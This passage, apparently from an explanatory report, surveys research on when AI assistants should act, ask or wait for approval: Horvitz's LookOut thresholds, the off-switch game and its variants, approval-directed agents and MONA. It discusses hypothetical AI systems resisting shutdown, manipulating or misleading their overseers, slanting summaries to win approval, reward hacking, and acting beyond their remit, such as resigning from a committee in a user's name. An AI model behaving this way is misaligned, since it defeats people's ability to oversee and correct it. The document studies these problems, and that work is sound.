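- Asking: 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*
- Doing nothing: 0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. Acting and asking are equally good when *p* = 0.6 + 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 3/4. The assistant should do nothing when *p* is below 1/3, ask when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and act when it is above 3/4. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at *p* = 1/2, where either choice is worth 0.5 and asking would be worth 0.7.

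The same steps work for any values. Write *u* for utility, with *A* for acting, *D* for asking (Horvitz calls it dialog) and *N* for doing nothing, and with *G* and *¬G* for the user having and not having the goal. The two crossing points are:

- From doing nothing to asking: *p* = [*u*(*N*,*¬G*) − *u*(*D*,*¬G*)] ÷ [*u*(*N*,*¬G*) − *u*(*D*,*¬G*) + *u*(*D*,*G*) − *u*(*N*,*G*)]
- From asking to acting: *p* = [*u*(*D*,*¬G*) − *u*(*A*,*¬G*)] ÷ [*u*(*D*,*¬G*) − *u*(*A*,*¬G*) + *u*(*A*,*G*) − *u*(*D*,*G*)]

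In each formula, the numerator is what the bolder option loses if the user doesn't have the goal. The denominator is that loss plus what the option gains if the user does have the goal. An assistant should therefore need more confidence before doing something that would be more harmful if unwanted. Suppose a wrong action, such as a message to Marta's job candidate, would be much worse than an unwanted calendar window and has a utility of −3 instead of 0. The assistant should then act without asking only if *p* is above about 95 per cent, but it should still start asking at one third.

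Horvitz also lets the values change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the assistant fails to help, which lowers the threshold. The disruption caused by a question also matters a great deal. If it lowers both of Marta's values for asking in the table by 0.2, asking is worth 0.6 when she has the goal and 0.4 when she doesn't. Both crossing points then move to a probability of one half, and asking is never the best choice.

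LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly, as users of the MIT assistants did. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets thresholds directly is implicitly assuming some set of utilities.

In this scheme, the assistant asks only to get information, so it has no reason to ask when it is sure enough of the answer. Marta's permission matters only if whoever sets the utilities includes it. If she dislikes software writing to people in her name, a message sent without asking is worth less to her, even if she would have wanted it sent. Suppose she values it at 0.7 instead of 1. Asking is worth 0.8 when she has the goal, so it beats acting at every probability, including certainty, and the calculation produces a strict approval gate.

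### What the calculation assumes

For the thresholds to work, the assistant's probability estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that when it estimates 80 per cent, the user has the goal about 80 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 60 per cent when the assistant estimates 80, an assistant using the table above will act and get an average of 0.6, when asking would have been worth 0.72.

Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The share in a normal inbox is probably much smaller, so this training could make a system overestimate the probability that a message is relevant, unless the designer corrected for the difference. LookOut kept learning from each user's behaviour, which may have helped, but Horvitz gives no figures for its calibration.

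The MIT assistants' confidence scores weren't probabilities, so the 0.67 for Marta's invitation doesn't mean that two in three such predictions are correct. Their thresholds can still work as long as predictions with higher scores are right more often and Marta can see from the record where to set the thresholds. But she would have no basis for using the crossing points in Horvitz's formulas.

The value of asking also depends on the user answering correctly. If Marta approves every request without checking it, asking leads to the same action as not asking but takes longer, so it is never the best choice.

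It is also hard to know how much an interruption bothers the user. Horvitz collected data on how long several LookOut users spent reading a message before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this pattern to time its offers. The data helped it choose a better moment to interrupt, but they didn't show how bad an interruption is compared with a missed appointment or a wrong action.

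The assistant also decides whether to ask about each message separately under this scheme. At a probability of 40 per cent, asking is worth 0.68 and doing nothing 0.6, so if Marta opens 50 such messages in a day, the assistant should ask her 50 times. Each question gains only 0.08 on average, which approval fatigue could easily cancel out. A designer could try to include the fatigue in the utilities, but then the utility of asking would depend on how many questions the assistant had already asked.

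LookOut also had to decide only whether the user wanted to schedule something, which is an unusually simple question. When Marta types "clear my Friday", she certainly wants something done, but the assistant can't be sure what. It would need a probability for each plausible meaning and a utility for each action under each meaning. If it were 90 per cent sure that the team meeting should move but only 50 per cent sure about the interview, it would be better to ask about the interview alone than about the whole plan.

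### Tests and later use

Horvitz's paper reports no experiment comparing LookOut's thresholds with a simpler rule, such as always asking, and its only measurements of users are the timing data. So the calculation shows what an assistant should do if the numbers used are right, but not whether people using LookOut were better off.

Both groups expected people to use their systems. Maxims, an email assistant from Maes's group, worked with the mail program Eudora on Macs and PCs, according to MIT News. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, Maes said she expected her email system to become a product within about two years. Microsoft showed LookOut in a 1998 television commercial. The commercial conveyed Horvitz's hopes for the future of such systems, according to Microsoft's web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In April 1999, Horvitz filed a patent application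 that covers the choice between acting automatically and suggesting an action for the user to approve.

The framework has lasted longer as a way of thinking about design. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems" in his course slides. Approval gates today often keep only part of it. Huang and Zhou describe one that depends on the possible harm, as Horvitz's utilities do, but not on how likely the user is to want the action. Such a gate needs no calibrated probability, but the assistant has to ask Marta before sending a message to the candidate, whether it is 50 or 99 per cent sure that she wants it sent. Many of those questions will have an obvious answer.

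## The off-switch game and the value of waiting for approval

An approval gate protects Marta only if her assistant doesn't bypass it, and an assistant working in her own accounts may well be able to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent with that ability will still wait for approval if it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to choose well. The same mathematics shows how much an approval is worth when the person sometimes chooses badly.

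"The Off-Switch Game" responds to the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Earlier researchers had tried to remove this reason, but their best design was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

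### The robot's three options

In the off-switch game, a robot (any autonomous system) is considering one action on behalf of a human. It can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is propose-then-confirm, where she refuses by using the off switch.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, which is negative if the action harms her. If the robot is off, nothing happens, which is worth zero.

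| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, so they share these payoffs. But only the human knows *U*, and she can't write down her preferences fully enough to tell the robot in advance. The robot has only a belief about *U*, meaning a probability for each value *U* might have.

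Suppose Marta's assistant is considering sending a message to postpone Friday's interview. With 90 per cent probability, this helps her and has a value of 10. With 10 per cent probability, the candidate has a rival offer that expires on Friday, and the delay loses Marta someone she badly wants to hire, which has a value of −50. Marta knows whether the candidate has such an offer, but the assistant doesn't. If it sends the message right away, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If it waits for her approval, Marta approves the message if it would help and refuses it if it would lose her the candidate, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9.

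### Why the robot waits

The paper's main theorem covers any belief the robot might have. If the human is rational, meaning she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better than both.

The human lets the action go ahead if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad. For every value of *U*, waiting therefore gives the same result as the better of the robot's other two options, acting or switching itself off. A robot that decides alone has to pick one of those options for all values of *U*.

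The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts: the expected losses that the human prevents and the expected gains that she lets through. In Marta's case these are 5 and 9. Waiting is worth 9 and sending the message without asking is worth 4, so the advantage is 5. Waiting can also allow good actions that a robot deciding alone would have dropped. If the message had only a 50 per cent chance of helping, sending it without asking would be worth −20, so an assistant on its own would do nothing. Waiting would still be worth 5, because Marta would approve the message when it was good.

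The theorem holds even if the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that the action is good, though the advantage is then small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it is an instance of a known result in decision theory: information never lowers the expected value of a rational choice if there is no penalty for getting it. Horvitz also treated a question as a way to get information when he set the thresholds for LookOut, but he included a penalty for interrupting the user, and this game has none.

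If the assistant were certain that the message was worth 10, it would have nothing to learn from asking Marta. Waiting for her approval would also be worth 10 if she were rational, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer acting or waiting. Any chance that she might refuse by mistake would then make acting better.

Waiting also helps only if the human's choice depends on her interests. Suppose Marta approved 80 per cent of requests at random. Waiting would be worth 80 per cent of 4, or 3.2, so the assistant should send the message without asking, which is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which may stop the robot but gives it no information about whether the action was good.

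### A person who makes mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgment and random choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has almost complete information about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving, so a responsible designer wouldn't let the toddler shut the car down.

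For less extreme cases, "The Off-Switch Game" assumes a "noisily rational" human, who is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and when it is very large her choices are close to random. If β is 10, Marta approves the good message 73 per cent of the time and the bad one less than 1 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.5, which is still more than acting is worth. If β is 50, she approves the good message 55 per cent of the time and the bad one 27 per cent, and waiting is worth 3.6, which is less than acting is worth.

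Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope is how fast the human's probability of approving rises as the action gets better. A correction is any choice she makes that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on *U*, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they came at random.

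Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly when a robot with such a belief should stop waiting for a noisily rational human. Waiting is best, or tied for best, as long as |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). For example, an assistant that expects a benefit of 4, with a standard deviation of 4, should wait if β is at most 2. If the standard deviation is 8, it should wait if β is at most 8.

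Modelling approvers as noisily rational may make them look more reliable than they are, because a noisily rational person hardly ever approves a disaster. The people who approved Citibank's disastrous payment to Revlon's lenders did so because they misunderstood what the software would do.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it less certain than that leads it to wait for approval more often, but it then serves the human less well, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A robot with no idea what a person wants can't tell which action to propose, and the person doesn't get a good plan just by refusing a bad one.

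### How good an approver has to be

The value of asking Marta depends on three numbers. Let *d* be her catch rate, *g* the share of good actions she approves, and *c* the cost of asking, in the same units as the gains and losses. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 × *g* − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − *d*) − *c*, and acting is still worth 4. Asking therefore beats acting when

0.1 × 50 × *d* > 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *g*) + *c*

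The left side is the losses she prevents. The right side is the gains she blocks by mistake, plus the cost of asking. If she approves every good message and asking costs 1, asking breaks even at a catch rate of 20 per cent. Nurses who double-checked a wrong dose in a simulation had a catch rate of a third, which would be enough here.

| Approver, when asking costs 1 | Good actions approved (*g*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Value of waiting |
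|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| Fairly careful | 95% | 60% | 5.55 |
| Break-even | 100% | 20% | 4 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Refuses a fifth of requests at random | 80% | 20% | 2.2 |

The break-even approver and the random one have the same catch rate, but waiting for the random one is worth much less because she also blocks good messages. If Marta refuses 10 per cent of good messages, the break-even catch rate rises from 20 to 38 per cent. If she approves fewer than about 56 per cent of good messages, waiting for her is not worthwhile even if she catches every bad one.

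The case for asking also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 1 per cent of its messages are bad, a perfect approver prevents an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. But if each rare bad message loses Marta 500 instead of 50, she again breaks even by catching 20 per cent of them, provided that she approves every good one. Approval gates can therefore be worthwhile even for a very reliable agent, if they cover the few actions that could do serious damage.

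Marta catches more bad messages when she reads carefully, but careful reading takes more time. Suppose a glance takes time worth 1 and catches 30 per cent of bad messages, while reading the whole email thread takes time worth 3 and catches 90 per cent. If she approves every good message either way, the net gain from asking is 0.5 with the glance and 1.5 with the full reading. But Marta decides how carefully to read, and the assistant can only predict her choice.

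All of this, like Horvitz's thresholds, assumes that the assistant's figures are right. An assistant that underestimates how often it is wrong will ask too rarely. An assistant also shouldn't stop asking for approval just because it has concluded that Marta isn't paying attention. It might be wrong, and she might prefer to start paying attention.

The calculation adds a penalty for asking to the approach of Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They dropped the bell-shaped belief and the assumption that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which they considered unrealistic. They showed that the robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. For Marta's interview these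 are 0.9, 10, 50, *g* and *d*. (The printed theorem has *d* where its proof has 1 − *d*, and the proof is right.) The robot is no longer guaranteed to wait, but there is an exact rule for when it should, whatever kinds of mistakes the human makes.

### Repeated questions and the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, tested three assumptions of the original game one at a time: that it lasts a single round, that the human is rational, and that asking is free. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game, in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with her. A corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or turn it off.)

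With more than one round, the robot has a reason to ignore the off switch. In Freedman and Gleave's example, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. In a single round it would obey, but with rounds left it can stay on, skip the bad action and propose the good one next, which serves her better. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which means the robot should drop this proposal but stay on. If she still chooses "off", the robot has no reason to resist. Most approval screens already separate rejecting an action from shutting down the agent, so refusing a calendar change doesn't uninstall the assistant.

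People also find it harder to judge a long plan than a single step, and a robot that expects them to make more mistakes has less reason to wait for their approval. Breaking the plan into small steps makes each one easier to judge but multiplies the questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. It might never do anything its owner objects to, but it would be practically useless. When answering questions is a burden, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave think such a robot could still be fairly safe if it obeys when told to stop, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

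Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a step in which the robot learns what the human wants. They objected that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns the human's preferences, and that it is odd to model a mistaken person as someone who sometimes aims for the worst result. In their version, the human first sends the robot comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these, then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask her, or stick with the old one.

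The original results largely hold. If asking carries no penalty and the human is rational, deferring to her is never worse than deciding alone. If she makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain enough about her tastes. This is still true if some recipes are so similar that she can't tell which she prefers. But if the robot is penalized for sending messages and has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a human who never makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for messages. That advice is hard to follow, because an interruption still disrupts Marta even if she decides not to mind it.

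In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. One version kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, and never asked her. Three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked, and they made similar decisions. An agent can therefore fail to ask simply because its developers left uncertainty out of the model.

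The original result can also fail when there is more than one robot. Agrawal and colleagues studied two robots that would each wait for approval if the other were off. When both are on, they still wait if the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. But they may not wait if the actions affect each other, as they would if two assistants each booked a flight for the same trip.

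### Orders from a fallible person

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human answers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reverses these roles. In each round the human gives an order, and the robot decides whether to obey. The human knows her own preferences but may give an order that doesn't serve them, and the robot learns about those preferences from her past orders. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

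A robot that makes the best use of a human's orders provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It can always follow the current order, so it departs from the order only when it expects something else to be better. The two robots behave identically only if the human never gives a wrong order. If she sometimes does, the robot that infers her preferences eventually does better, and the worse her orders are, the more it has to gain. But it takes longer to learn from someone who makes many mistakes, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

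These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues simulated choices among ten actions to test what happens when it doesn't. If the robot's model left out some of the things the human cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. That would mean Marta's assistant is safer considering too many reasons why she might want to keep an appointment than too few.

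A robot can also detect that its model of human preferences is missing something, if it infers whichever preferences would make the human's orders most probable. After a single order, such a robot should almost always agree with it, because some set of preferences usually explains it. So the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one checks whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would often have refused, its model probably can't represent what the human cares about, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of what the robot had lost through missing information, and did no lasting harm when nothing was missing.

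Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make robots err on the side of obedience. The robot in their model can't ask questions, but an assistant that disagreed with one of Marta's orders could tell her why and let her choose, which would often be better than obeying or overriding her.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, thought that wrong models were a more serious problem for the off-switch game. The game gives the robot a reason to listen when the human's instructions reduce its uncertainty. But people most need to correct a system when its code contains an error, and the error may be in the part that represents uncertainty. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper*, Carey's paper argues for systems that would obey a shutdown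 command under weaker assumptions, for example if one small, verified module works correctly. In a personal note on his work with Freedman, Gleave illustrates the problem with an assistant that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she is biased against admitting her real tastes. An approval gate enforced by ordinary software outside the agent's control doesn't depend on what the agent believes about her.

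### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The versions above all assume that the human knows how good the action is, or at least knows what she wants well enough to compare the options. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information the other lacks. Marta's case is usually like this, since she knows her own plans and the assistant has read the emails.

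In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

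Suppose the assistant always waits for approval but can't tell her which code it has. If her machine runs version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If it runs version 2.0, approving is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. They do better if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking, since that code does little harm on the wrong machine, and asks only about the version 2.0 code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

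If the request said which version the code was for, she would approve only the two matching combinations, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always wait without making the result worse if it can tell the person everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything it knows. If it knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask. The original theorem is the special case in which the human is the better informed of the two.

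Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the best assistant ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, always asking yields 7/6, but running one kind of code without asking and leaving the other to her yields 4/3. Letting the assistant send a slightly wider range of messages can also make it ask less. In some games, adding one possible message changes the best assistant from one that always waits to one that hardly ever does. More information or communication never lowers the best payoff the two can reach, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it serves the person.

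Part of the benefit comes from what the person can infer from being asked. In the first file example, once she knows how the assistant behaves, she can infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0. Garber and colleagues also consider someone who doesn't draw such inferences and judges only by what she can see. Giving her more information can lead to worse results, because it changes her answers without revealing what the assistant knows. An assistant that wanted only what was best for her could therefore have a reason to show her less, if it could choose what she saw.

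## Approval-directed agents and the MONA experiments

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which waits for a person's real answer, an approval-directed agent predicts the answer and usually acts on its prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this design in 2014, and researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested a training method with a similar aim.

### Predicting what a person would approve

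*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent overseen by Marta that could question a predictor in ordinary language might ask, "If Marta understood the situation and had a few hours to think, how good would she say this action is, on a scale from 0 to 1?"

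For Friday's interview, Marta's assistant might predict a rating of 0.6 for offering the candidate Tuesday, 0.5 for leaving the interview as it is, and 0.05 for telling the candidate that Marta is ill. It would offer Tuesday, and Marta would find out afterwards. But asking Marta is also an action, so if the assistant predicts that she would rate a question at 0.8, it asks her instead. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, an overseer should sometimes require the agent to consult her even if it already knows what she wants. The agent will then also consult her when it mistakenly believes it knows.

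The design can therefore include a step where the assistant asks for real approval, but the assistant uses its own prediction to decide when to ask. If it has overlooked the candidate's train ticket, its model of Marta will omit the ticket too, and the assistant may see no reason to ask.

In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves it expects will win the game, whether or not anyone understands them, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer would approve of. Christiano later called such agents "act-based", a term that also covers agents that imitate what a person would do. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the term with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests before any search. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose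 after a long search. An act-based agent tries to do the human equivalent, which is what a person would want it to do now if they had thought it over at length.

An approval-directed agent acts only when an action looks good to both the agent and its overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano gives several reasons why this may matter less than it seems. The agent mostly predicts the overseer's ratings instead of asking for them, so one person could oversee dozens of agents with little effort. It can predict how the overseer would rate an action if they spent hours on a decision that would really take them ten seconds, or if they had powerful computers and a staff of assistants. It can also use predicted ratings for very small steps. A chess program could predict how its overseer would rate each choice of which line to examine next, and sound judgments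 on millions of such choices might produce better chess than the overseer could play.

Longer reflection is also risky, because someone who thinks about a question for long enough may end up with different priorities. Christiano therefore preferred to predict what the overseer would say under conditions close to ordinary life, such as after a few hours at her desk.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how the overseer uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates stopping at a safe bridge 0.995 and leaves the other ratings unchanged, crossing still has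 an expected rating of 0.99, but stopping now has one of about 0.995 (0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1), so the agent stops.

An assistant that learns from approval clicks gets only a yes or no, which doesn't show how bad a refused action would have been. If it simply picks the action most likely to get a yes, it would treat a 1 per cent chance of annoying Marta the same as a 1 per cent chance of ruining her.

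### Training an agent with a few reviews

In a later post, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turns the idea into a protocol with two learning programs. Program A proposes actions, and program B can challenge them.

1. A proposes an action. In 99 per cent of cases, the system simply carries it out.
2. In the other 1 per cent, the system asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system carries out the action and B's payoff is 0.
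3. If B challenges the proposal, the system notifies the human operator.
4. The operator investigates, with the help of as many further agents of the same kind as she needs. These helpers are more cautious, because B gets a chance to challenge every action they propose.
5. She gives A a payoff of 1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a payoff of 1 or −1 for the challenge.
6. The system drops the proposal, and A makes a new one.

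This would be almost useless as an approval gate. Suppose A proposes 10,000 actions and 500 of them are bad. On average, B sees only five of the bad ones. Even if B challenges all five, the system carries out the other 495, so the catch rate is at most 1 per cent.

The protection has to come from training. A learns only from the proposals that the operator scores, so it learns to act as if she will score every one. If this reduces the share of bad proposals from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the next 10,000 proposals will include 50 bad ones instead of 500. Training would prevent 450 bad actions, while B's challenges block fewer than one on average.

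If the operator will find a challenge justified with probability *p*, B's expected payoff from challenging is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. B would therefore not challenge a proposal with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, unless the operator rewards B for pointing out serious risks even in actions that would have turned out fine.

The protocol needs many more actions than one person's calendar provides. If Marta's assistant proposed 200 actions a month, B would see two of them. If 5 per cent of proposals were bad, Marta would score a bad one about once every ten months. A developer could combine many users' scores, but the assistant would then learn more about what people in general approve of than about what Marta approves of.

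Training also has to start with an agent that makes mistakes, and the system carries out nearly all of them. That may be acceptable for calendar entries, but Christiano acknowledges that for some problems even a few failures are too many.

The helpers in step 4 are meant to let a person judge proposals from a system more capable than she is. Christiano's wider research programme, iterated distillation and amplification, builds on this idea. In amplification, a person works with copies of the current system so that she can judge more than she could alone. Developers use her judgments to train a better system, whose copies help her in the next round. In approval-based amplification, the new system learns to get high ratings from the assisted person. It could instead learn to imitate her, which gives it less reason to manipulate a rating. But imitation works badly for tasks that a machine does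 better than people or in a very different way.

Christiano's protocol for approval-based amplification depends on three hopes: that the system can explain its proposals almost as well as it can choose them, that the assisted operator can judge the explanations, and that A does not learn to undermine her judgment. He once thought a slightly less capable program could filter what A and B showed the operator. He dropped the filter after concluding that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, and he called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come."

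### Deference and foresight

The design is attractive partly because the agent should defer to people without a special rule. *Abstract approval-direction*, another post by Christiano, considers an agent that could learn more about its user by taking her brain apart. An agent that wanted a perfect model of her preferences might see some value in that, but an approval-directed agent only has to predict that she would object to decide against it. Similarly, if the overseer would rate shutting down above every other action, the agent shuts down, even if it thinks it could serve her better by staying on. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants, this agent can defer even when it is certain, provided that it correctly predicts her rating.

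An overseer also doesn't need to know how everything will turn out. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, she only has to judge which is more likely to contain it, given what the agent knows. Christiano thinks this makes actions much easier to evaluate than whole futures. She still has to understand everything relevant that the agent knows, so Marta would have to know what was in the candidate's emails. Christiano treats it as an open question whether AI helpers can give an overseer that understanding.

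Christiano also expected mistakes in the design to have mild effects. If an overseer didn't care enough to evaluate actions properly, the agent would behave carelessly, but it wouldn't work against her, and she would soon notice. This seems plausible for an agent that manages a calendar, but a careless agent with access to a bank account could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

The main drawback is that the agent can't benefit from a good plan that its overseer wouldn't recognize as good, even with the help it imagines her having. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be about as useful as goal-directed ones, but he listed this drawback among his biggest concerns.

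The agent might also manipulate its overseer. Christiano points out that it has a reason to do so only when it shows her an action, not when it carries the action out unseen. But it learns from the actions it shows her, so it may learn to produce ones that distort her judgment. He notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. Later experiments have found that language models can learn to mislead the people who rate them.

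Using predicted approval might avoid part of the problem. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) takes up a distinction that the AI researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that tries to maximize the approval it will receive has a reason to change Marta's mind first. If it instead evaluates each plan by how Marta would judge it today, a plan to brainwash her scores badly because she would hate it.

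The post identifies two obstacles. First, an advanced agent might need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned substitute has to stand in for the person, and the substitute may be wrong. Second, the substitute is limited to what the person knows, so it can't judge a plan in a branch of physics she has never heard of. The post cites people who take pride in being honest as evidence that the mechanism can work at all. Such a person might badly want the approval of someone he admires, but he won't use a trick to get it, because he imagines what that person would think of the trick. The post doesn't claim to have a way to build this into a machine.

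### Could a predictor of approval become a goal-seeker?

Christiano argued that an agent with even a crude model of people would avoid the worst mistakes. The agent needs very little understanding to predict that its user wouldn't approve of an action that kills her. A roughly correct model would also predict that she wants the agent to ask her what to do and not to manipulate her, which would give her the chance to correct the model's other errors.

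Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this optimism. In Christiano's summary of the objection, a program trained to predict approval might come to predict that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, under its own definition of utility, which wouldn't exactly match what people value. It might then predict approval for a terrible, irreversible action because that action scores best under its definition.

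A smaller version of this could happen with a calendar. Suppose Marta's assistant learns from 500 of her decisions that she approves of whatever gives her more time to write, and this rule fits every example. If the assistant later gains access to her email account, the same rule may predict that she would approve if it resigned from a committee in her name. The assistant would then be acting as if its goal were to maximize her writing time, though nobody gave it that goal.

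Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought this would be a bad prediction, and that a good predictor should notice that it was wrong or at least doubtful. It looks absurdly wrong to a person, though he allowed that it might seem so obvious only because we are people predicting other people.

Ryan Carey, who also questioned the off-switch game's reliance on a correct model, thought Christiano's argument worked best for actions similar to those people normally take. An agent that searches widely for the highest rating is more likely to choose an action it has overrated. Suppose it considers 1,000 messages and predicts Marta's rating accurately for 999 of them, but mistakenly gives a terrible message a rating of 1. The agent will probably send the terrible message, so its average accuracy matters less than its accuracy about the action it chooses. Limiting the search to messages that a person might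 write would reduce the danger, but would also rule out some good ideas.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experiments would settle such disagreements in time. In a related exchange with Christiano, he worried that a simple system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its tests resembled its training.

### How MONA changes training

The 2014 proposal was a thought experiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) cite it as having a similar aim to their own method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which they tested on real systems.

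MONA is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. It addresses reward hacking, where the system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps are needed together and neither would be enough alone. Ordinary training can encourage this because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow:

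- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that, and so on
- MONA: reward now + approval now

The number γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, which she must make without seeing the action's results. Because the training is short-sighted, any foresight has to come from the overseer.

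Suppose a developer trains Marta's assistant on whether she approves its proposals. At nine it summarizes the candidate's emails for her, and at ten it proposes moving the interview. Under ordinary training, leaving the train ticket out of the summary increases the assistant's total reward, because Marta is then more likely to approve the move. Under MONA, the only reward for the summary is the rating she gives it as a summary. If she can't tell that anything is missing, a slanted summary scores no better than an honest one, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to slant it.

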